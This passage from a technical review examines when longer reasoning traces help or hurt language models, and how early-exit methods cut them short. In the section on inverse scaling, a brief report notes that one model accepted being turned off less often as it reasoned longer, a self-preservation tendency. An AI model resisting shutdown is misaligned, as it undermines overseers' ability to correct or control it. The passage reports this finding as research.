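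A drop in accuracy like DeepSeek-R1's would appear even if longer reasoning always helped, because models write more on harder problems. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right with a short trace, and a long trace raises both figures by five percentage points. If 90% of the short traces and 20% of the long ones are on easy problems, accuracy is 89.5% for short traces and 56% for long ones.

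Zhai and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether problem difficulty explains why longer traces are less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 traces no longer than the median for their difficulty level were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 79.8% for all traces, so the longer half must have been right about 72% of the time. The gap between shorter and longer traces is therefore about 16 points within difficulty levels, compared with about 17 points when the levels are ignored, so the benchmark's five difficulty labels explain very little of it. The labels are crude, though, and two problems at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model.

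The length limit may also have lowered accuracy in the longest groups. Zhai and colleagues capped traces at 8,192 tokens but don't say how they scored the ones that reached the cap. They count an output as correct only if its final answer matches the reference, so a trace cut off before answering would presumably count as wrong. Mathematical text usually takes more than one token per word, so DeepSeek-R1's longest group probably included many traces near the cap. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens, so either the cap didn't apply to that model or one of the figures is wrong.

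Even after accounting for difficulty and the cap, length could be a symptom of failure. A model that has misunderstood a problem may keep writing because none of its attempts work. Zhai and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-R1's longest traces as a sign that the model is struggling.

### Forcing a model to continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known early attempt to change reasoning length directly. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then controlled how long it reasoned with a method they called budget forcing. They shortened a trace by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and lengthened one by replacing that marker with "Wait" whenever the model tried to write it. Budget forcing raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

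*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of s1's improvement with length to the cap on its reasoning. Raising the cap improves accuracy, but this shows only how much being forced to stop early had lowered it. Adding "Wait" past the model's natural stopping point gave inconsistent results, with accuracy rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth.

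*Budget Internalization* (2026) found a similar result in Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit. Adding "Wait" made the trained model write more, but it did not restore the gains from longer reasoning that the training had removed.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing on s1 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose from 28.2% at the lowest limit to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On MATH-500, the best limit was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

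These results need caution because the counts don't add up. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues report that 142 AIME answers changed from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which would be a net gain of 111 correct answers on 60 problems. The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, but they used a setting that should give the same output every time, so the score should change only by whole problems. The pattern by difficulty is more believable because Zhai and colleagues also found that harder problems need a longer prefix.

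### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. They tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, using one setup in which the prompt asked for a particular amount of reasoning and another in which it didn't. They sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions.

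One task asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt contains up to five irrelevant probability statements or Python snippets. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right. With more, accuracy fell to 85–90% on the probability version and about 80% on the code version. Its traces often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material.

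DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the probability version with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Its accuracy showed no such fall when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, so part of the difference may exist because distraction made the answers longer. The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both setups.

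Another version used questions that resembled famous puzzles. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding irrelevant statements often raised accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from details such as sleep, stress and hours of study. Study hours correlated most strongly with the true grades (0.73). As its reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it the details and grades of other students largely corrected this. Without such examples, results for other models were mixed.

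These tasks show that inverse scaling can happen, but not how common it is, because Gema and colleagues were looking for failures. They also report that longer reasoning kept accuracy high on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K.

Gema and colleagues also asked questions with no correct answer, such as how the model felt about being unplugged. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. The researchers chose to analyse this set of questions because its trend was clear, whereas most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends.

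### Right answers that the model later abandons

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured harmful overthinking in individual traces. They split each trace at line breaks and forced an answer after every prefix, including the empty one, by adding a first-person statement of suddenly having the answer. The smallest sufficient budget, like the k* of Zhai and colleagues, is the number of pieces in the shortest prefix that gives a correct answer. Overthinking counts as harmful if such a prefix exists but the full trace ends in a wrong answer.

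Most of the experiments used models that answer questions about images. On six benchmarks, these models could often answer correctly without a reasoning trace. On average, they had a correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on about 10% of questions. The highest rate was 23.3%, for R1-VL on mathematical questions with diagrams, although the paper's abstract gives 21% as the largest gain from stopping in time.

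Caldarella and colleagues also tested two models on text-only questions.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, no trace | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped at first correct reply | Average pieces, full trace | Average pieces, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
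| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The harmful overthinking rate is the difference between a model's accuracy with the full trace and its accuracy when stopped at the first correct reply, which can only be identified with the answer key. For Qwen3 on the AIME, the rate is 33.3%, about as much as the full trace improves accuracy over no trace.

The first correct reply may also be a lucky one. Qwen3 got 44.2% of the GPQA questions wrong with the full trace, and on half of these it chose the right option at some cut. Three random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time, and the average Qwen3 trace had more than 100 cuts. Guessing rarely works on AIME problems, but a single forced answer can still be a number that is only tentative in the trace. Caldarella and colleagues count a question as solved after one correct reply, so their rate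 isn't directly comparable with the accuracy degradation that Guan and colleagues measured.

After the first correct reply, the chance that a later cut also gave the correct answer dropped quickly and levelled off at about 20% after 100 more pieces. The 20% figure includes only traces that continued for that long, which are probably the ones where the model had the most difficulty.

Among questions that a model answered correctly at some cut, it later lost the answer on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Caldarella and colleagues argue that random guessing would have produced the opposite pattern, since guesses succeed more often with a list of options. This is a reasonable argument against guessing as the main explanation, but the two formats contained different questions. The options may also protect a correct answer, since a model that miscalculates may get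 a number that isn't on the list and check its work. Asking the same questions in both formats would separate these explanations.

For the image questions, another model compared the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 harmful cases and labelled what had gone wrong. The reasoning models more often reinterpreted the image or changed their answers without a good reason than made arithmetic errors. Arithmetic was not the main cause for any combination of model and benchmark. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring while explaining that herring would increase.

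### Models compressed to fewer bits

Developers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of their failures, quantized models reached the right answer in the trace but did not give it as their final answer.

The 52% comes from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, after the AWQ method reduced its weights to three bits. GPT-5 sorted the errors into types, using instructions the researchers refined until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

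| Version of the model | Accuracy | Average trace, in tokens | Errors after reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 | 19 of 72 (26%) |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 71.6% | 6,800 | 39 of 142 (27%) |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 66.4% | 8,000 | 64 of 168 (38%) |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 47.0% | 23,400 | 139 of 265 (52%) |

Each method produced more errors of this type, but the GPTQ version had about the same proportion of them as the original model. Larger models also lost less accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model lost an average of four points after three-bit AWQ.

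Long traces could result from a damaged model's confusion without causing any of its errors, so the researchers tried an intervention. They ran the full-precision and AWQ versions on identical text and compared their next-token probabilities, which differed most on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols. They then lowered the probability of the hesitation words during generation. This cut overthinking errors by up to 58% in the AWQ version and raised its accuracy by up to 14.2 points. Across five models and five benchmarks, it shortened traces by 12–23% on average while mostly maintaining or improving accuracy. Penalising random words had no consistent effect. These results are good evidence that hesitation causes some of the failures in heavily compressed models, though many of their errors remain.

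### Promising approaches dropped too soon

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a different failure they call underthinking, in which a model abandons an approach that would work and tries something else. On the 2024 AIME, reasoning models switched approach about five times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, and the wrong answers were more than three times as long. Problem difficulty confounds this comparison, as it does Zhai and colleagues' length groups.

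Wang and colleagues gave two distilled DeepSeek models the correct answer and had them judge whether each abandoned approach could lead to it. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge considered sufficient to reach the correct answer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the judges wrongly approved 18% of the bad approaches in a test on 90 examples. If those mistakes were independent, a response with six bad approaches would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved. The chance rises with the number of approaches, and one example in the paper has 25.

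"Thoughts Are All Over the Place: On the Underthinking of o1-Like LLMs" tests a way to keep a model on each approach for longer, by lowering the probability of words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively". It reports that this made QwQ-32B-Preview more accurate on all the difficult test sets it used, without further training.

Later work also treats premature switching between approaches as a problem, but refines the remedy. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching becomes more common as MATH-500 problems get harder, and that it occurs more often in wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (2026) argues that suppressing every switch also blocks useful ones. To test whether an abandoned approach would have worked, its method returns to a point where the model switched and makes it follow the previous approach to a final answer, rather than relying on a judge's opinion. The method then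 trains the model to stay with promising approaches and leaves it free to drop the others.

Underthinking and harmful overthinking can look alike, since both leave something correct early in a trace that ends wrongly. In harmful overthinking the model had already reached the answer, whereas in underthinking it had only found a method that would have led to it. The remedies are also similar. Penalising words such as "wait" shortened traces in the quantized models, and penalising words such as "alternatively" made QwQ-32B-Preview pursue each idea further. In both cases, part of the problem was that the model changed direction too readily, which trace length alone doesn't capture.

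### Which problems gain and which lose

Whether more reasoning helps depends on how often the model is already right. Let p be the chance that its current answer is correct, r the chance that the next stretch of reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

change in accuracy = r × (1 − p) − s × p

More reasoning improves accuracy as long as p is below r / (r + s). If r is 10% and s is 5%, that threshold is 67%.

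In the experiments, longer reasoning generally helps on competition problems because the model's first attempts are often wrong. Qwen3 more than doubled its accuracy on the 2025 AIME by writing a trace, even though it abandoned some correct answers along the way. When the task is as simple as counting two pieces of fruit, the model's first answer is almost always right, so longer reasoning can do little except lower its accuracy.

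The values of r and s also depend on the task. A model can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, which makes errors easier to find and right answers easier to confirm. A description of one student contains nothing that can confirm a predicted grade, so further reasoning mostly gives the model chances to replace its guess with a worse one. When the model could check its prediction against other students' grades, the harm largely disappeared. Questions about images may have a similar weakness if the model rereads its own description of the picture more than the picture itself.

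Researchers disagree about why long reasoning introduces errors. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues argue that every step carries some risk of a mistake, that the risk depends on how hard the step is, and that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. That paper instead attributes the errors to the limited capacity of the model's attention.

Logic puzzles don't fit neatly into either group. In Gema and colleagues' tests, the longest of five attempts at the same puzzle tended to be the least accurate, even though more reasoning should help when a model can check a completed grid against the clues. In these long attempts, the model tried every arrangement and expressed doubt about its own deductions. Prompting for more reasoning gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its traces grew, and o3 improved only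 on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues.

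## Why models continue after reaching an answer

In the pen trace, the model reaches £12 in step 3 and then writes seven more steps. Some researchers attribute this kind of behaviour to the reward used in training. Others look for a cause in the question, which may prompt a wrong first guess or leave out necessary information.

### When length costs nothing

The reward explanation is that DeepSeek's scoring rule ignores length, so the model loses no reward by continuing. Zhai and colleagues model this mathematically and claim to prove that overthinking is the best strategy under any reward that ignores length.

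In their model, a problem needs K successful moves. At each step the policy, which is the model's rule for choosing what to do next, can advance, idle or stop. An advance succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Idling, which includes checking and rephrasing, never brings the answer closer. When the policy stops, it earns 1 if at least K advances have succeeded and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

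J = P(at least K successes) − λ × E[T]

where E[T] is the expected number of steps and λ is the price of each step. If the reward ignores length, λ is 0. The theorem is that no policy with a finite expected length is then optimal.

Zhai and colleagues prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal by constructing a better one for any such policy. The new policy copies the original, except that whenever the original would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps making attempts until it has K. The new policy therefore always succeeds. They argue that the original sometimes fails, because if it makes M attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

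### Whether the model can tell that it has succeeded

The figure (1 − p)^M is correct only if the number of attempts is independent of their outcomes. Suppose the problem needs one success and the policy advances until it gets one. If it stopped after three attempts, the third must have succeeded, so the chance that all three failed is zero. This policy always succeeds and needs 1/p attempts on average, or about 1.1 if p is 0.9. If the problem needs K successes, the average is K/p. A policy with a finite expected length can therefore be optimal, and the theorem as stated is false. The rival policy in the proof also depends on knowing when it has reached K successes.

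The argument does hold for a model that can't tell whether it has succeeded. It has to choose how many attempts to make without feedback, and each extra attempt slightly raises its chance of success. For a problem that needs one success, attempt n adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to that chance, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The table uses p = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.01 per attempt.

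| Attempts | Chance of success | Gain from the latest attempt | Chance of success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9599 |

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and the model can't tell whether it has succeeded. Without a penalty per attempt, another attempt is always worth making. With a penalty of 0.01 per attempt, the model should stop after two, because a third would raise the chance of success by only 0.009. If p is 0.3, the same penalty makes it worth continuing to the tenth attempt, whereas a model that could recognise success would need 3.3 attempts on average.

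The theorem only partly explains why a model continues, even if the model can't recognise success. The gains come only from advancing, so the best strategy is to redo the sum repeatedly. Idling never helps, yet it makes up much of the text that Zhai and colleagues call redundant. The gains also shrink quickly. Going from three attempts to four prevents about one error per 1,100 outputs, a difference that would be barely detectable in a training run that compares 16 outputs per question. If a further attempt can also spoil a right answer, the best length may be finite even with no penalty for using more tokens.

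Real models probably have an imperfect internal signal of whether an answer is right, since the probe that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained could often, but not always, separate right answers from wrong ones. A reward that ignores length gives a model little incentive to learn to use this signal to stop. Even when the model can detect that its answer is right, short and long traces earn the same reward. The reward therefore allows overthinking in that case, but something else must cause it.

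### How length changes during training

Training that ignores length does not always make traces longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew throughout training, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often makes responses much shorter with no length penalty, especially early on. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which outputs shrink while the model picks up basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to plan how to combine them.

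*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that responses kept getting longer even on questions the model already answered correctly every time. DeepSeek's training method scores each output relative to its group, so when all 16 outputs are correct, they all score zero. Training gets no signal from those questions, so their reward can't have selected the longer responses.

According to the paper, the habit of continuing past an answer spreads from hard questions to easy ones. On hard questions, phrases that open a new line of thought sometimes lead to a right answer, so training makes them more likely. The phrases then appear on easy questions too, and each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning. On both easy and hard test problems, the phrases became more frequent and the reasoning longer, with more growth on the hard ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't show whether the phrases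 cause the longer reasoning or the reverse.

On this account, a reward that ignores length still matters because it doesn't correct the habit of continuing after an answer. If longer outputs earned slightly less, 16 right answers of different lengths would get different scores, and training would favour the shorter ones.

Some of the extra reasoning that doesn't help on an easy question may also come from training that helped on other questions. Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflection improved models' first answers.

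### A first guess that disagrees with the reasoning

The reward applies to every question, so it can't explain why a model writes far more after its first answer on some questions than on others of similar difficulty. *The First Impression Problem*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes that the model makes a quick guess when it reads the question. If its reasoning then reaches a different answer, the model is more likely to go back and reflect.

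To measure the guess, the researchers made each model answer 64 times without reasoning, then calculated how far these direct answers were from the model's final answer. For multiple-choice questions, this distance is the share of direct answers that differ from the final answer. In the invented results for the pen problem, six of the 16 direct answers are £12, the final answer, and the other ten (62.5%) differ from it.

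The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on counting letters in words, logic questions and AIME problems. They split each set into a low-conflict half and a high-conflict half. Traces in the high-conflict half were 21% to 43% longer. On the letter-counting task in Chinese, for example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 557 tokens in the low-conflict half and 736 in the high-conflict half.

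Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. The researchers point out that the model took about as long to reach its first answer whatever the degree of conflict, which suggests that the questions were similarly hard, though the length of a first attempt is only a rough measure of difficulty.

They also ran two experiments on the distilled model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model first stated an answer, then let the model continue from its own reasoning.

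| Questions | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, question deleted | Reduction after first answer | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 541 | 453 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 1,082 | 783 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| Logic questions | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 54% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

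The gains on AIME were one problem and three problems out of 30, and the researchers attribute them largely to traces that had previously got stuck repeating themselves. Deleting the question removes the source of the guess, but it also removes what a model needs for genuine checks, such as whether it read the question correctly. The experiment shows that access to the question prompts much of the later text, but a wrong guess is only one possible reason for this.

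The other experiment changed the guess but kept the question the same. The researchers took the 500 letter-counting questions with the least conflict and fine-tuned the model on 50 statements of a wrong answer to each. Traces averaged 455 tokens, 28% more than the 356 after fine-tuning on wrong statements about other questions. For the 500 questions with the most conflict, they trained the model on correct statements, and traces averaged 412 tokens, 31% fewer than the 601 in the matching control. These results are the best evidence that a guess affects trace length, but they come from one model on one simple task. A model that has learned the answer may also reach it sooner, which would shorten the part of the trace before the first answer.

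The researchers found that the model's attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when it began to reflect. They suggest that this makes the guess influence its reasoning again. Deleting the question cut the difference in reasoning length between high- and low-conflict letter-counting questions from 31.5% to 15.2%, so some of the difference persists even when the model can't look back at the question.

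### Questions that can't be answered

A model can also continue because the question has no answer to find. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed a necessary fact from 582 GSM8K word problems and compared models' responses to the altered and original versions. It also recorded how often each model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

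| Model | Tokens, original question | Tokens, fact removed | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning phase) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question lacked a fact needed to answer it, and most were less likely than GPT-4o to point this out. OpenAI's o1 did so more often than GPT-4o, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at declining to answer. GPT-4o also failed to point out the missing fact more than half the time.

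In 95.5% of its traces, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average in the second step. It then reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and tried assumptions. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models lack critical thinking and don't "dare" to decline to answer.

A less psychological explanation is the training reward. If every training question has a reference answer, replying that a question can't be answered always gets a reward of 0, while a guess occasionally gets 1. Without a penalty for length, another attempt is always worth making. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline, even on unanswerable questions, which fits this account.

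Fan and colleagues attribute overthinking to reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length, followed by distillation. They tested the effect of distillation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Its responses to GSM8K questions became longer, especially when a fact was missing, and it declined to answer less often. So a model can learn to overthink from very few examples without any reward, though the experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 learned to.

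### Reasoning loops

In the extreme case, a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause this, such as long division to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements, in which the model keeps repeating the same argument.

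| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat model) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning model) | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before instruction or reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Digit loops are about as common in models without reasoning training, so this training can't be their main cause. Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, though the rate varies widely among them. Loops are less common in ordinary use than on these tasks. On the 2025 AIME, no model looped on more than 10% of problems.

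Duan and colleagues attribute statement loops to an impasse, where the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent, and the sentences start to repeat the same meaning in different words, then in the same words. The model attends most to its latest tokens, so once these repeat, each repetition makes the next more likely, until the next token is almost certain. The comparison of looping and normal traces doesn't establish that the hesitation words start the loop, since the impasse could cause both.

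When a model falls into a loop, its activations change before its wording repeats. For a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, a detector based on these activations caught 76% of loops, an average of 49 sentences in advance, but raised false alarms on 28% of normal traces. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 traces were heading for a loop, the detector would catch 38 and wrongly flag 266 others.

A loop with no final answer earns no reward, so training can't have been selecting for it. The first-guess account may explain some loops. In that study, the distilled model got stuck repeating itself on 6.6% of letter-counting questions when its latest number was far from its direct answers, and on 2.8% when it was close.

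### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the behavior. A reward that ignores length explains why training doesn't remove surplus text. A habit learned on hard questions could explain why models also write surplus text on easy ones, and a wrong guess or a missing fact could explain why the problem is worse on particular questions. Attention to recent text explains why a model that has started to repeat itself can't easily stop.

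Zhai and colleagues hold that long traces are the best strategy under the reward, whereas *Anti-Length Shift* treats extra length on easy questions as a side effect that brings no reward. Researchers also disagree about whether models continue because they can't recognise a right answer or because they recognise one but don't act on it. Each of the following training experiments would start from the same base model and use a reward with no length penalty.

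| Change to training | Result that would favour one explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train one copy on easy questions only and another on easy and hard ones | Traces on easy questions grow only in the mixed copy, so the habit spreads from hard questions | Traces grow equally in both |
| Tell the model, in training and in use, whether each answer it proposes is right | The model stops soon after a right answer, so it had continued because it couldn't tell | The model continues anyway |
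| Add unanswerable questions and reward the model for identifying them | Traces on new unanswerable questions become short, so the reward had discouraged declining | The model still doubts at length and then guesses |
| Measure the first guess throughout training | Text after the first answer shrinks on the questions where the guess becomes right | The two are unrelated |

In the first-guess study, fine-tuning the distilled model on short solutions roughly halved the length of its letter-counting traces. High-conflict questions still produced traces 26.7% longer than low-conflict ones, compared with 31.5% before. Most of the relative difference that the first guess seems to make therefore remained after training for brevity.

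## Stopping the model early

Researchers find a sufficient prefix after the trace is complete, with the answer key in hand. To save any tokens, a developer has to find one while the model is still writing, without knowing the right answer. Ending the trace at that point is called early exit, and most methods repeat the same loop:

1. Let the model write until it reaches a possible stopping point, such as the end of a step or a word like "Wait".
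2. Compute a signal from the text, from the model's probabilities or from a trial answer.
3. If the signal passes a threshold, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model reply. Otherwise, discard any trial answer and continue.

The probe-guided exits described earlier use this loop, with the probe's confidence as the signal. The check has to adapt to each trace because keeping the same fraction of every trace works badly. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) kept only the first 20% of the steps in traces that had ended correctly. The model still answered 60.8% of these problems correctly on MATH-500, but only 35.1% on GPQA.

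### Repeated numbers and repeated answers

Repetition in the text is the signal that takes the least compute to detect. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps had the same last number. On MATH-500, this cut the average trace by 68%, from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. They explain that DeepSeek-R1 routinely restates intermediate quantities before it does the final calculation. If the model solving the pen problem had written "18 ÷ 3 = 6" and then "So there are 6 groups", the rule would have stopped it before it used the price.

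The loss is still surprisingly large, because the same paper found that DeepSeek-R1 could usually answer MATH-500 questions from its first two steps. Zhai and colleagues don't explain how they obtained an answer after the stop. They may have taken the repeated number as the answer instead of letting the model reply. They give the sample size as 450, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. Both would fit a sample of 40, and even with so few questions the loss would be far too large to be chance.

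A text search works better when it looks for a finished answer. *ThoughtTerminator* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) predicted how hard each question was and set a token deadline accordingly. At regular intervals, it inserted a message giving the number of tokens left and searched the text for an answer in the required format. It stopped the model when it found one, or forced an answer at the deadline. Five reasoning models whose accuracy had ranged from 50% to 94% all ended up between 79% and 81%. The weakest gained 30 points, and QwQ-32B, the strongest, lost 14. The deadline probably stopped small models from generating endlessly but cut off useful reasoning in a larger one.

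Other methods ask the model for a trial answer at each check and compare the results. If Aₜ is the trial answer at check t, the model stops when the last k answers agree:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ = … = Aₜ₋ₖ₊₁

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested one such rule, Answer Convergence, on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The model solved 83.3% of the problems on each of two AIME exams with its full traces, and none with this rule. Early trial answers can agree because the model keeps making the same bad guess. In the pen example, 10 of 16 forced answers are wrong before step 1 and nine of 16 are wrong after it. If all the wrong answers are £36, the first two trial answers will both be £36 about 35% of the time.

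Dynasor checks the model's answer at fixed token intervals and stops the model after three matching answers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it saved 7% to 16% of tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +4.0 points. It was safer than Answer Convergence because it stopped later.

### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang and colleagues' own method, DEER, requests a trial answer whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", then measures how confident the model is in it. For a trial answer of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i, the confidence is

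C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The model stops if C exceeds 0.95. Suppose the pen model's trial answer has two tokens, "£" with a probability of 0.99 and "12" with 0.92. C is then 0.954 and the model stops. If the second probability were 0.90, C would be 0.944 and the model would continue.

Because C is an average, a doubtful token lowers it less in a longer answer. If four tokens of a five-token answer are certain and the other has a probability of 0.80, C is 0.956, which passes.

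| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 64.2% | 69.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.7% | 42.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 84.0% | 19.1% |

These averages cover four mathematics sets and GPQA. The gain for the distilled model probably comes more from a weak baseline than from overthinking. Its full traces scored 23.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports full-trace accuracy for the same model on four of the five sets, and its figures are higher than DEER's on all four (48.0% against 31.3% on GPQA, for example). The baseline may be weak because a length limit cut off many of Yang and colleagues' full traces, in which case any method that shortened them would have raised accuracy. The QwQ-32B row is also doubtful, because its full-trace accuracy and token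 count on MATH-500 are identical to those of Qwen3-14B.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to write the end marker itself straight after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using only the confidence score gave the lowest accuracy of the three versions the paper compared, and using only the end marker did better. The paper suggests that models learn in training to write the marker when they judge an answer to be right.

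### The probability of stopping

A model gives the end marker some probability at every token, so a program can check how close the model is to stopping without asking for an answer. Song and colleagues' method, ThinkBrake, compares the marker with y*, the most likely other token, at the end of each sentence. It stops the model when

ln( p(y*) / p(end marker) ) ≤ τ

They set τ to 0.1 for most models, so the marker has to be at least 90% as likely as the best alternative. If "So" has a probability of 0.40 and the marker 0.37, the margin is 0.08 and the model stops.

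Using the ratio rather than the difference matters when the model is unsure what to write next. If the best alternative has a probability of 0.05 and the marker 0.01, the difference is only 0.04, but the ratio is five to one, so the model continues. Song and colleagues also tried a version that uses the difference. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it saved 57% of tokens, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 64.1% to 47.0%.

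They prove that, when the model always picks its most likely token, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the marker's probability by e^τ at the end of each sentence. For τ = 0.1, this raises the probability by only about 10%, which may explain the modest savings. The next table shows results averaged over four mathematics sets and two science sets.

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Reasoning tokens saved |
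|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

The two models with the largest savings also lost the most accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 76.2% to 62.8% on the 2025 exam, even though Song and colleagues had used this model to choose τ. Phi-4-Reasoning needed a τ of 2.5, which stops the model when the marker is only a twelfth as likely as the best alternative. The threshold therefore has to be chosen separately for each model family.

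*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) inserts the end marker temporarily and measures the entropy of the first token of the model's reply, using natural logarithms:

EAT = −Σ p(w) × ln p(w)

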